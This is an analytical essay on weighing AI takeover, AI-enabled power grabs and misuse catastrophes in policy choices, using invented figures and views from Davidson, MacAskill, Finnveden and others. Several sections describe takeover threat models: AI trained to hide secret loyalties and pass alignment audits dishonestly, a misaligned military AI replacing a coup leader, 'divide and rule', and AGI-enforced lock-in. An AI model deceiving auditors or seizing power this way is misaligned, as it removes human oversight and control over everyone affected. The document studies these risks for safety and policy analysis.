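Even a perfectly accurate probability for each catastrophe would not be enough to choose between policies. A forecaster who gives a single figure for power grabs is averaging over all the policies that governments might adopt, so readers cannot tell from it how each policy would change the risk.

Two forecasters can give the same overall probability of a power grab and disagree about how much the government's choice affects it. In the worked example's invented figures, the risk is 7% with licensed projects, 4% with open access and 12% with a single project. Suppose one forecaster accepts those figures and thinks the government has a 50% chance of choosing licensed projects, a 30% chance of choosing open access and a 20% chance of choosing a single project. That forecaster's overall probability is (0.5 × 7%) + (0.3 × 4%) + (0.2 ×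 12%) = 7.1%. Another forecaster who thinks the choice makes no difference might give 7.1% for every option. A survey of overall probabilities would record the same answer from both, although the first thinks the risk is 8 percentage points higher with a single project than with open access.

To estimate an option's effect from a headline figure, an analyst first has to make the figure cover the same event and period as the table, for example only power grabs over the next 20 years. The analyst then works out which policy the figure assumes and uses the figure as the estimate for the option closest to that policy. The other options need their own estimates, and splitting the risk into stages and asking which stages each option changes helps in making them.

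For a power grab, the stages might be that a small group gets far better AI than everyone else, that it tries to seize control, and that it succeeds. With invented numbers again, the probability might be 20% × 70% × 50% = 7% with licensed projects and 30% × 80% × 50% = 12% with a single project. The 5-point difference comes from the first two stages, so a critic can see which estimates to dispute. Davidson's list of warning signs suggests what evidence would help with each stage, including the gap between the leading AI companies and open models, how transparent governments and companies are about their use of AI, and the safeguards in automated armies.

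Estimating differences this way helps when the estimates for both options share the same error. If the forecaster has overestimated the chance of success by a factor of two for both, the results become 3.5% and 6%. The single project is still worse on this risk, although its disadvantage is half as large. Such errors matter more when the analyst compares one risk with another, because halving the estimates for one risk and leaving the others alone can change which option comes out best.

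Some studies do estimate the effect of protective measures. Williams and colleagues asked participants to suppose that AI let half of all non-experts make influenza virus. The median expert then put the yearly risk of a large epidemic at 1.25%, up from the original 0.3%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if developers kept their models' weights secret and protected the models against attempts to bypass safeguards, and if companies that sell synthetic DNA had to check customers and orders.

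These figures can inform the misuse column of the worked example. Open access rules out secret weights, so its misuse risk should stay closer to the higher figure. But governments could require DNA companies to check orders whichever option is chosen, so only part of the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% should count in favour of restricting AI. The study did not cover how keeping weights secret would affect the chance of a power grab.

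The MIT survey has a similar limitation. Its second scenario was defined as an effort against all the risks, so the results cannot show whether a particular measure lowers one risk and raises another. Participants estimated a lower chance of catastrophe from all 24 risks under this scenario, by 7 points for power centralisation and 9 for weapons and cyberattacks. They were free to imagine any sensible package of measures, and Saeri and colleagues kept the description short so that details would not sway the answers. Participants were also not asked which measures would work or what side effects they might have.

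Researchers have practical reasons for rarely asking for these differences. The survey already covered 24 risks in two scenarios and asked who is vulnerable and who is responsible, and the team judged that a finer breakdown would have been too much for participants over three rounds. Comparing three policy options would require three estimates for each risk, and each option would need a description detailed enough that everyone pictured the same thing.

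Accuracy is also hard to reward. A government will choose at most one option, so nobody can check the forecasts for the others. Forecasters who care about their record have little reason to work hard on those forecasts.

The wording of such questions also matters. People asked "How likely is an AI takeover if the government merges the AI projects?" may imagine the circumstances in which a government would do that, such as a crisis with China. A crisis by itself makes takeover more likely, so their answers would include the danger of the crisis and make the merger look worse than it is. It is better to describe one world up to the day of the decision, then ask for the probability of each catastrophe under each option the government could choose that day.

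## Judging how bad each outcome is and whether it could be undone

The worked example assigns severity weights of 1 to AI takeover and 0.2 to a misuse catastrophe, and leaves the weight of a power grab, *s*, open. Writers on these risks usually compare the outcomes in words, so an analyst who wants numbers has to infer them from the arguments.

The weight given to an outcome has to reflect both its immediate harm and the damage it does to everything that comes after. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today will mostly compare deaths. By that measure, a pandemic that killed half the world would be half as bad as an AI takeover that killed everyone. Longtermists, who think the interests of people in the distant future matter a great deal, care more about whether humanity could recover. *Irrecoverable collapse*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces this concern to the philosopher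 Derek Parfit.

### Recovering from a misuse catastrophe

A pathogen could end humanity only by reaching almost everyone and killing or sterilising nearly all of them. Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh, who reviewed the research in *Extinction of the human species* (2025), knows of no credible account of a natural pandemic doing this. Researchers worry more about engineered pathogens, but disagree about how much. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, in a 2017 paper, called the chance that a biological weapon would be the main cause of extinction "extremely low". The philosopher Toby Ord put it as high as 1 in 30 for the coming century. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nobody can give a robust figure.

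He also describes mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. In 2024 a group of biologists called for a halt to work on them because the organisms might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Mirror bacteria could kill people directly and also damage the survivors' food supply.

Even a very deadly catastrophe would probably leave survivors. Luisa Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, considers three cases and asks whether humanity would die out within about a generation:

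| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive ruin, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

She expects extinction to become more likely than not only when the population falls to somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000 people. In the mildest case, stored food and goods would keep many people alive for between one and ten years, during which they could learn to farm or fish. Between one and two billion people already practise subsistence farming. But survivors might not learn in time. The members of the Franklin expedition, stranded in the Arctic, slowly died because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did.

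Rodriguez's main argument is that survivors would live in many separate groups and that all of them would have to fail. Suppose eight million people survive and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups fail independently, the chance that all *n* of them die out is 0.99ⁿ:

| Size of each group | Number of groups | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 800 | About 1 in 3,000 |
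| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 1 million | 8 | 92% |

She finds it implausible that a group of 100,000 or more would face odds as bad as 99%, and a population of 100 to 1,000 may be enough to repopulate the Earth.

The calculation suits droughts and local famines better than deliberate attacks, because attackers could release a second pathogen that reaches every group, so the groups would not fail independently. If there were a 5% chance of such an attack killing everyone, the risk of extinction would be at least 5%, however many groups there were. Rodriguez acknowledges that her figures are too low if the groups' fates are linked, and she leaves a second catastrophe out of her analysis. A collapse would deprive attackers of laboratories and data centres, but pathogens already in storage could still spread.

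Humanity could survive a catastrophe but never recover from it. *Irrecoverable collapse* defines this outcome as a world in which population, science, technology and industry never return to their former levels. Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video based on a chapter of the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, is optimistic about recovery. If 99% of people died, 80 million would be left, about as many as lived in 2500 BC, but they would still have machines, buildings and libraries. The main concern it raises is that survivors might need easily accessible coal to rebuild industry, and those deposits are running out.

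Past disasters are only a partial guide to recovery. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans, and Europe's population recovered within two centuries. Hiroshima regained its population about a decade after the atomic bomb. But Hiroshima had the rest of Japan to draw on, and no collapse on record has killed more than a fifth of the world's population.

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?* (2022), which she now labels outdated research, Rodriguez concluded that survivors could rebuild industry, though perhaps much more slowly than the first time. She thought the biggest threat to recovery was extreme climate change, which could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

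*Population After a Catastrophe* is more pessimistic, arguing that slow growth would leave the survivors exposed to further dangers for a long time, and that a preindustrial society with depleted fossil fuels might never industrialise again. It concludes that preventing such catastrophes should rank alongside preventing existential ones. One reader doubts that the death of 90% of people would return every part of the world to a preindustrial state.

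Haydn Belfield, who wrote a book chapter on collapse and recovery, thinks a catastrophe is unlikely to lead to extinction or permanent collapse. In a comment on the A Happier World video, he argues that a more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, because they might be much worse than today's.

Suppose, using invented shares, that 10% of misuse catastrophes end in extinction or permanent collapse (weight 1), 40% in a recovered world with worse institutions (weight 0.2), and 50% in full recovery (weight 0.04). The average is (0.1 × 1) + (0.4 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.04) = 0.2, which is the weight used in the worked example. Someone who agreed with everything else but thought only 2% would be permanent, and moved the other 8% to full recovery, would get about 0.12.

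### Why a regime that uses AI might last

Past dictatorships needed people to work and fight for them, and they had to survive their leaders' deaths and, in most cases, pressure from other states. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that AI could remove these weaknesses. If machines do the work and the fighting, strikes and uprisings lose their force because the regime no longer needs people. AI systems could keep pursuing a leader's goals after the leader died. If one regime controlled the whole world, no foreign government could help overthrow it.

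MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) adds that leaders might not die if AI led to treatments for ageing or to digital copies of human minds. He imagines Stalin filling the army, the police and the Politburo with copies of himself. A regime might also design future generations, most of whom he expects to be AI systems, to approve of it. It would then not need surveillance or repression.

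MacAskill summarises a method for preserving a regime's rules that Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman set out in *AGI and Lock-in*. A group that already dominates the world could:

1. Write down the rules and train an AGI to understand and enforce them.
2. Give that AGI authority over the police and army, including every robot and military AI system.
3. Store copies of the AGI in several places so that nobody can destroy them all.
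4. Reload the original from time to time to check that the working versions have not drifted from their goals.

The last step would be like bringing back the people who wrote a constitution to ask what they meant. But the whole method relies on being able to align an AGI reliably.

The result would be lock-in, a state that is very hard to change for a very long time once reached. Finnveden and his co-authors count a feature of society as locked in when far fewer long-run outcomes remain plausible than before. Society can therefore keep changing after lock-in. For example, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world, the dominant country's government might change greatly over the centuries, but the world could still end up different from how it would have been under the other country.

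A regime does not need all these technologies on the day it seizes power. MacAskill describes leaders who can secure their rule for 10 years and use that time to secure another 20, then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Suppose a regime has a 10% chance of falling in every decade. It then has about a 35% chance of lasting a century and a 0.5% chance of lasting five. If the chance of falling instead starts at 10% and halves each decade, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling. Both regimes are equally likely to fall in their first decade, so early weakness is a poor guide to how long a regime will last.

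MacAskill argues that outcomes other than extinction could also have lasting effects. Some doubt this because empires fall and values change, so the effects of most actions may "wash out" over time. He replies that past upheaval does not guarantee future upheaval, because much historical change came from mortality, new technology and competition, and advanced AI could end all three. He expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future could be, mostly through events other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

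A reader of Forethought's *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* objects that actors who fix their values forever will lose to those who can still change. This objection is strong while a regime has rivals, but weaker once one group controls the world. It would also be weaker if attacking became so much harder than defending that nobody could conquer anyone else.

Many power grabs would not go that far. 80,000 Hours points out that someone who seizes one government could still be a long way from making every important decision about the world's future. A dictator in a single country would still face foreign rivals, and a later government might undo much of the damage. So *s* has to be an average over power grabs of very different sizes.

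How bad a dictatorship would be also depends on what the regime does. Unchecked rulers have committed some of the worst crimes in history, such as the Khmer Rouge's killing of about a quarter of Cambodia's population. A kinder dictatorship could still do lasting harm if it made one group's moral blind spots permanent, as would have happened if the Victorians had locked in their views. However, AI might make even people with no political power very rich, and a ruler with nothing to fear would have less reason to silence critics. 80,000 Hours finds these hopeful arguments plausible but not particularly compelling.

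### Whether people would survive an AI takeover

People disagree about whether an AI takeover would kill everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that an AI system could cause extinction without wanting it, for example by changing the Earth's environment to suit its goals. But a civilisation that could use resources throughout the solar system would need only a tiny fraction of them to keep humans alive, since humanity currently runs on less than a ten-trillionth of the Sun's energy output. If even a few powerful AI systems had a slight reason to preserve people, such as curiosity or a promise made during the takeover, that might be enough. Still, the takeover itself could be violent, and the AI systems might decide to kill people who could resist.

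Whether humans would survive an AI takeover obviously matters to people alive today. MacAskill argues that it matters less for the long-run future, because the AI systems would probably build a growing civilisation either way. Anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad in the long run must therefore think the AI civilisation would be worse than the human one, not just that some civilisation is better than none.

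He makes a similar point about extinction from other causes. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually develop a technological civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe at about 50%. With both chances at 50%, the chance that nobody would replace humanity is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. If the replacements were as good as humans on average, the loss from extinction would be about a quarter of what people usually assume. Someone who thinks human civilisation would be much better than its replacements would estimate a larger loss.

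A longtermist therefore has to judge who would run the future well. MacAskill sees no strong reason to judge whether humans would do better than AI systems but refuse to judge whether some groups of humans would do better than others.

### Davidson's case that a human takeover might be worse

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note, Tom Davidson (2025) tentatively leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. He challenges the assumption, which someone who fears AI takeover most may make, that a human in charge would at least have human values.

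Davidson first compares an ordinary AI system with an ordinary person. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish or cruel when they could get away with it, and everyday life still does. Developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour, and can monitor them much more closely than anyone can monitor a person. Davidson found the AI models of early 2025 kinder, more patient and more honest than most people. He therefore expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would.

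Comparing a human takeover with an AI takeover requires comparing the people and AI systems that would actually seize power, not a random person and a random AI system. In an invented example, values are scored from 0 (worthless) to 10 (ideal). Of 100 people, 90 score 5 and would never seize power, and 10 score 3 and would. Of 100 AI systems, 90 score 8 and would never seize power, and 10 score 0 and would. The AI systems score higher on average (7.2 against 4.8), but among those that would seize power, the people score higher (3 against 0).

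Davidson accepts that this selection makes AI takeover look much worse, because a takeover suggests that alignment failed and because AI values might vary more widely than human ones. But he argues that seizing power is stronger evidence of whether an AI system accepts limits than of what its ultimate goals are. Developers might give a system good values but fail to teach it not to pursue them by force. If five of the ten AI systems that seize power in the example score 8 and the other five score 0, their average is 4, which is better than the humans' 3.

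Selection also makes human takeover look worse, because someone who takes over the world is more likely than average to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous, and might want revenge or enjoy cruelty. Davidson thinks AI systems are less likely to have such motives. But some people behave badly only to get power and might behave better once they have it, and a takeover with AI might depend more on technical foresight than on the ruthlessness that past coups required. Davidson also expects an AI capable of taking over to avoid huge mistakes, for example in handling threats and dangerous new technologies, though a human ruler who followed AI advice could avoid them equally well.

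The argument is weakest where it extends from early-2025 chatbots to future systems. Davidson acknowledges that developers will increasingly train AI on long tasks with automatic scoring. This could produce systems that care about finishing tasks and using resources efficiently, and that might fill the future with things of little value to humans. He still expects them to keep some concern for people from the rest of their training.

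A LessWrong commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* argued that Davidson's conclusion would be right if alignment turned out to be easy, but wrong if developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning that rewards results. Difficult alignment would make an AI takeover more likely and the AI's values worse if one happened.

Another commenter pointed out that AI systems often learn goals their trainers did not intend. One system meant to identify tumours learned to identify rulers in the images instead. Davidson expects AI systems to have goals that people can recognise, because humans and AI systems pick out many of the same concepts. The commenter expected this to become less true as systems grew more complex, but conceded that there was no strong evidence for such a change.

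The same commenter thought AI systems much more likely than humans to cause extinction, because almost no competent person wants extinction. Another replied that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler needed other people's cooperation, they argued, but a ruler who could replace everyone with machines might kill nearly everyone and leave the rest powerless. The first commenter answered that people mostly want things from other people, such as love or fear, and that survivors could still change the regime one day.

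A commenter argued that alignment research should be judged by borderline cases, where it turns a narrow failure into a narrow success and leaves humans in control. In a narrow failure, the AI systems would probably have kept some human values, so alignment looks less valuable than it does when human control is compared with the worst kind of AI takeover.

### What these views imply for *s*

To turn such views into a weight, rate the long-run future at 100 if neither kind of takeover happens, then rate it after each kind of takeover. The loss is the fall from 100, and *s* is the loss from a power grab divided by the loss from an AI takeover. These ratings are invented, and none of the people discussed above gave such numbers:

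| View | Future after AI takeover | Future after power grab | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI destroys everything of value; most human regimes eventually fall | 0 | 90 | 0.1 |
| AI destroys everything of value; a human regime lasts but keeps half the value | 0 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Both permanently leave nearly everyone without a say | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| AI keeps fairly good values; the human ruler is selfish or cruel | 50 | 25 | 1.5 |

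The first view is close to that of people who stress extinction and the chance to recover from a dictatorship. Davidson's tentative conclusion is closer to the last view. The two sides differ because they disagree about how good the values of an AI that seized power would be and whether a human regime would last.

A small chance of extreme cruelty can also push *s* above 1. Suppose an AI takeover leaves a future worth 0. A power grab has a 90% chance of leaving one worth 50 and a 10% chance of leaving one worth −1,000, because the ruler tortures people on a vast scale. The average is (0.9 × 50) + (0.1 × −1,000) = −55. The loss from a power grab is then 155 and *s* is 1.55, even though the power grab has a 90% chance of turning out better than the AI takeover. One commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* made the similar point that a person might prefer extinction to a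 ruler who inflicts severe suffering.

An analyst who is unsure which view is right should average the losses before dividing. Suppose the first and last views in the table are equally plausible. The average loss from an AI takeover is (100 + 50) ÷ 2 = 75, and from a power grab (10 + 75) ÷ 2 = 42.5, so *s* is 42.5 ÷ 75, or about 0.57. Averaging the two values of *s* directly would give 0.8, which is too high because it gives them equal weight even though an AI takeover does twice as much damage on the first view as on the last. Averaging the losses assumes that both views measure value on the same scale, which people with very different ethics may not accept.

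### Irreversibility as a tiebreaker

When two outcomes seem about equally bad, a natural rule is to guard first against the one that nobody could undo. The rule is sound if the comparison counted only immediate harm. For example, two catastrophes might each kill ten million people, but one would also end elections permanently. An analyst who compared only deaths would rate them equally bad, and permanence would be a good reason to guard first against the one that ends elections.

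Permanence can also break a tie when the weights are very uncertain. If a reversible outcome turns out worse than expected, people can still undo it. But reversibility counts as an extra advantage only if the weights do not already include the chance of recovery.

The rule fails when the weights already include the long-run future. Suppose a regime does one unit of harm a year, which adds up to 50 units if it lasts 50 years and 1,000 if it lasts 1,000. The second total is 20 times higher only because the regime lasts longer. Doubling it because the regime is hard to remove would count permanence twice. The same mistake is easy to make with estimates of "existential risk", because the usual definition, which ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, covers extinction and the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

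One way to check whether a weight already includes permanence is to imagine that someone finds a way to undo the outcome after 50 years. If the weight would fall, it includes permanence and needs no further adjustment. All the values of *s* in the table include it because they rate the whole long-run future, so using permanence as a tiebreaker would count it twice.

The rule applies to outcomes, and whether a policy can be reversed is a separate matter. A government can repeal a law that licenses AI projects, but it may not be able to undo a takeover that the law failed to prevent.

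If both outcomes are permanent, the rule doesn't help choose between them, and AI takeover and a worldwide power grab may often both be permanent. The commenter who preferred a human takeover because survivors might one day change it was assuming the regime would be temporary. If the methods in *AGI and Lock-in* worked, people might survive for thousands of years without ever getting that chance. The choice would then depend on how good each future was and how likely each was to last. A dictator might choose to give up power, and an AI with good values might hand control back to people, so either kind of takeover could in principle end without a revolt.

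## Allowing for the ways one catastrophe leads to another

The worked example adds the three risks as if they were unconnected, which can make the sum misleading. Two catastrophes may share a cause, such as a race between developers. One may trigger another, as when a dictator puts AI systems in charge of a robot army and they later take over. One may also prevent another, because a regime that controls all advanced AI can stop others from building a dangerous system.

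### Common causes

Racing and weak security each raise several risks at once. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* is as worried about hackers as about leaders, because an intruder could secretly alter the training code so that the company's AI serves the intruder.

A shared cause can make the sum too high. Suppose that licensed projects have a 20% chance of ending in a frantic race, and that catastrophes happen only in a race. In a race, the chance of AI takeover is 50% and the chance of a misuse catastrophe is 15%. The overall chances are then 10% and 3%, as in the worked example, but both happen in 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.15 = 1.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% if they were unrelated. If AI has taken over, a misuse catastrophe adds little to the loss, so the sum is too high by up to 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 points.

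That error is small. A shared cause matters more when judging a measure that removes it. If power grabs also happened only in a race, halving the chance of a race would halve all three risks and save 5 + 0.3 + 3.5*s* points. An analyst who treated racing only as a misalignment problem would count just the 5. Someone who raises their estimate of takeover risk because they expect more racing should usually raise the other two as well.

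### From misuse to concentrated power

A misuse catastrophe could give a government a reason to take emergency powers. If a terrorist used AI to start a pandemic, the government might put all advanced AI under one authority, read private messages and postpone elections. It might keep those powers after the pandemic ended.

Suppose, for illustration, that one misuse catastrophe in ten led to a power grab in this way and the worked example's figures left this out. The chance of a power grab would rise by 0.6 percentage points with open access, 0.3 with licensed projects and 0.2 with a single project. Open access would still have the lowest chance, at 4.6%, but its advantage would shrink. The analyst would also have to check for double counting, because the weight of 0.2 on a misuse catastrophe already allows for a recovered world with worse institutions, which may be the same harm.

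Fear of misuse can concentrate power even if no catastrophe happens, because it gives companies and governments a reason to develop AI in secret. 80,000 Hours points out that companies already use some models without releasing them, and that access to the best systems could be very limited if their abilities become more dangerous. A government that chose licensed projects might therefore merge them after a narrowly averted attack. If there were a 20% chance of that, the chance of a power grab under the licensing option would be (0.8 × 7%) + (0.2 × 12%) = 8%, one percentage point more than in the worked example.

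### How a power grab could put AI in charge

In his interview with AXRP, Davidson described one way a power grab could lead to an AI takeover. A president believes the military's AI is loyal to him, but it is secretly misaligned. He gives it control of a robot army and stages a coup. The coup succeeds even though nobody has solved alignment, and the AI later replaces the president.

In a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson argues that people who attempt a power grab would take steps that "massively increase AI risk". They might:

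- train AI to hide its loyalty to them and to pass alignment audits dishonestly;
- deploy AI widely without proper safeguards;
- get one company's AI systems into the military;
- carry out plans from an AI adviser that they do not fully understand and that nobody independent has checked.

Finnveden, a research analyst at Redwood Research who wrote the underlying report with Davidson and Hadshar, adds that a coup leader cannot easily ask people to monitor the AI, because most people would oppose the coup.

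A misaligned AI could also encourage the power grab. In a strategy Davidson calls "divide and rule", the AI offers greedy people chances to gain power, and gains influence each time they accept. He compares this to the Spanish conquest of the Americas. Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) puts Cortés's force in the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521 at about 1,000 Spanish troops and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies. The Spanish later broke their treaties with those allies and took control of the whole region. The conquest shows that a small force can win by joining one side of an existing conflict, though smallpox also weakened all sides. Kokotajlo, who notes that he is not a historian, cautions that such cases prove nothing about AI.

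Would-be dictators may see this danger and hold back, a hope that Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised with Davidson. Filan argued that a company that gives its AI a secret loyalty has learned that AI can hide its goals, so it should worry that the AI is hiding other goals from the company. The head of an AI company already has a comfortable life, he said, and even a one-in-20 chance that a coup would end in an AI takeover should deter them.

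Davidson was not convinced. He thought the company might have sophisticated tests that it never taught the AI to pass, and that these might suggest the AI was safe. He also expects secret loyalties to come before AI can deceive its makers unaided, so the company need not conclude that AI can already do so. And a company that had decided to release the system would already have accepted some risk of misalignment, so adding a loyalty might not worry it much more. Filan replied that a coup would also require the company to spread its AI faster and more widely than it otherwise would. Davidson accepted this, and agreed that companies that fear misalignment are less likely to attempt a coup.

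This deterrent depends on what people believe about alignment. If everyone knew that researchers had solved it, plotters would have less to fear from their own AI. Davidson accepts that alignment research could raise the risk of a coup in this way, but he expects many companies to deploy AI widely whether or not anyone has solved alignment.

### Whether a power grab could prevent an AI takeover

A power grab might also lower other risks, since a sole AI developer would have nobody to race and could keep dangerous AI from terrorists. But 80,000 Hours notes that the struggle to become that developer could make everyone more willing to take risks. If people believe their rivals are about to seize power, they may try to seize it first. 80,000 Hours thinks it is unclear whether power concentration would raise or lower the other risks from AI overall.

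Davidson and Finnveden discussed how a human takeover could affect the risk of AI takeover in the comments on *AI-enabled coups*. The post claimed that work against coups is worthwhile even if a human takeover is only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people do this work. A reader objected that a human takeover might end the race that causes most of the risk of AI takeover. Suppose an AI takeover counts as a loss of 1 and would otherwise have a 20% chance of happening, so the expected loss is 0.2. A human takeover that removed this risk would replace that loss with 0.1. On these assumptions, a coup would reduce the expected loss whenever the chance of AI takeover was above 10%, and preventing it would do harm.

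Finnveden agreed that the remaining risk of AI takeover would be much lower after a successful coup. The coup would end the race inside the country, though not necessarily between countries. He said it would also suggest that "alignment is working," because an AI capable of taking over a country would have done so on someone's instructions and then handed the power back to that person.

But he thought the reader had drawn the wrong conclusion. If a coup succeeds and a human really stays in charge, the AI was probably well aligned, so it probably would not have taken over anyway. Successful coups therefore mostly replace futures in which nobody would have taken over. Suppose the chance of AI takeover is 20% in general, which is the figure the reader wrongly used, but only 3% in the cases where a coup would succeed. The coup then replaces an expected loss of 0.03 with one of 0.1, so preventing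 it reduces the expected loss by 0.07.

Another commenter doubted that a coup would lower the risk of AI takeover so much, for three reasons:

- The race between countries would continue, and it might still be reckless.
- A misaligned AI that had found people useful for taking over the United States might keep using them while it gathered more power, so a human who appeared to be in charge would prove little.
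- If the world had failed to prevent a coup that almost nobody wanted, it had probably neglected alignment too. Some of the same measures, such as alignment audits and good information security, help against both.

Finnveden answered that AI would have to be very capable before a coup was possible, so a country with a big lead could probably soon end the international race as well. He conceded that this would not work if the race was close. He partly accepted the second point and said the answer depends on definitions. An AI might be almost certain to end up in control but use a human leader for now because that helps in international politics. If this counts as an AI takeover, his argument still holds for the remaining coups, but if it counts as a human takeover, an AI takeover is likely to follow.

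An example with invented numbers shows how much the second and third objections matter. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the AI used in a coup is aligned well enough to give its leader lasting control. If it is misaligned, there is an 80% chance that it takes over openly and a 20% chance that it keeps the leader as a figurehead. Out of 100 coups, the leader then appears to be in charge in 76, and is a figurehead in 6 of those, a share of about 8%. If misaligned AI keeps a figurehead 80% of the time instead, the share rises to 24 out of 94, or about 26%. If the coup is also a sign that people neglected alignment, the 70% might fall to 50%, which raises the share to 40 out of 90, or about 44%.

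In a separate reply to the reader, Davidson conceded that his claim assumed that preventing coups does not affect the risk of AI takeover. He agreed that people should be very cautious about measures that lower one risk and raise the other, but he thought such measures were unusual. Besides making reckless steps by plotters less likely, preventing coups would weaken the incentive to race, since no one could gain personal domination by winning or be dominated after losing. It would also make it harder for misaligned AI to divide and rule.

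He thought that, besides audits and security, measures to stop insiders from adding secret loyalties would reduce both risks, because they also make it harder for a misaligned AI to pass its goals on to later systems. He was less sure about transparency, because someone who trusted one company to win the race and solve alignment might think that openness would get in its way. The exception he gave was a single centralised project, which he guessed would raise the risk of human takeover and lower the risk of misalignment.

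Finnveden also expected the effect to vary between measures. He thought it would be great if governments insisted on more alignment audits to protect against coups, but warned that other measures could raise the risk of AI takeover. These side effects matter more to someone who thinks a human takeover is only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. For them, a rise of half a percentage point in the chance of AI takeover would cancel the benefit of preventing a human power grab in 5% of cases.

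### Adjusting the weight of a power grab

The worked example can include power grabs in which people seem to win but AI later takes control. Let *q* be the share of power grabs that end this way. These have a weight of 1, and the rest keep the weight *s*, so the average weight is (1 − *q*)*s* + *q*, or *s* + *q*(1 − *s*).

Suppose *s* is 0.1, which is close to the view that AI would destroy everything of value while most human regimes would eventually fall. The table shows the expected losses in points, using the worked example's invented probabilities.

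| *q* | Weight of a power grab | Single project | Licensed projects | Open access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | **9.6** | 11.3 | 13.6 |
| 20% | 0.28 | **11.8** | 12.6 | 14.3 |
| 40% | 0.46 | 13.9 | **13.8** | 15.0 |
| 60% | 0.64 | 16.1 | **15.1** | 15.8 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 19.3 | 17.0 | **16.8** |

When *q* is low, the single project is best because it has the lowest risk of AI takeover. It also has the highest risk of a power grab, so its loss grows fastest as *q* rises. It ties with licensed projects at a weight of 0.44, where *q* is (0.44 − 0.1) ÷ 0.9, or about 38%. Above that, licensed projects are best until *q* reaches about 85%, and then open access is best. Someone who fears only AI takeover may therefore still have a strong reason to prevent power grabs.

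If *s* is 1, *q* makes no difference, because both outcomes are equally bad. If *s* is above 1, as Davidson tentatively suggests, a higher *q* lowers the weight, because AI control would be less bad than the human ruler. With *s* at 1.5 and *q* at 40%, the weight is 1.3. Open access has the lowest loss at both weights. The value of *q* therefore matters most to people who think a power grab would be much less bad than an AI takeover.

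The formula is correct only if the takeover column leaves out AI takeovers that follow a successful power grab. If the single project's 8% already includes them, raising the weight counts them twice. The analyst should then apply the weight *s* only to the power grabs that leave people in control. With *q* at 40%, the single project's loss would be 8.4 + (12 × 0.6 × 0.1) = 9.1 and the licensed projects' would be 11.0, so the single project would still be best.

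*q* may also differ between options. Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that two companies could check each other's AI for secret loyalties, and that one company's AI could control a military robot while the other's could shut it down. A single project would have no rival to provide these checks. Licensed projects with a *q* of 20% would be the best option if *q* were above about 27% with a single project.

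### What evidence could settle *q*

There is very little evidence about *q*. Davidson told AXRP that his rough probability of an AI takeover was about 10%, similar to his estimate for a coup in the United States, but neither figure is an estimate of how often one would lead to the other. He also supposed that a company deciding whether to release its AI might put the risk of hidden misalignment at 5% or 0.5%, but those numbers were illustrations and applied to the AI before anyone had used it for a coup. He also said he had not thought about whether training an AI to be secretly loyal would make it more likely to be misaligned.

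Dictators are a loose historical comparison, because they also depend on armed subordinates who may turn on them. Svolik (2013), in *Contracting on Violence*, argues that when a regime faces mass, organised and potentially violent opposition, only the army can defeat it, and the army uses this to make demands. In his model, the army is most likely to intervene in politics when the threat from the population is moderate, and his data on military interventions support this. *Preventive Repression* (2018) models a similar problem with security agents, who can gain political influence at the ruler's expense.

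Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) report that about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions. Almost half involved the military. We can't take that share as an estimate of *q*, because it covers only changes of leader, not the years in which the army stayed loyal, and it doesn't show how often soldiers kept power for themselves. Generals also have their own ambitions, whereas a well-aligned AI would have none that conflicted with its ruler's.

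Experiments could provide more direct evidence. Researchers could train several copies of a small model in the same way, give half of them a secret loyalty, and test whether those copies were more likely to develop other hidden goals. They could also put AI agents in a simulated coup and record how often the agents handed power to the person who ordered the coup and how often they kept it. But a model that detected the simulation might behave better than it would in a real coup, and results from weak models might not apply to systems capable of taking over a country.

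## Combining the estimates and finding where the answer changes

In the worked example, whose figures are all invented, the expected loss is 8.4 + 12*s* points for the single project, 10.6 + 7*s* for licensed projects and 13.2 + 4*s* for open access. The weight of a power grab, *s*, decides which is lowest:

| Option | *s* = 0.1 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single project | **9.6** | 14.4 | 20.4 |
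| Licensed projects | 11.3 | **14.1** | 17.6 |
| Open access | 13.6 | 15.2 | **17.2** |

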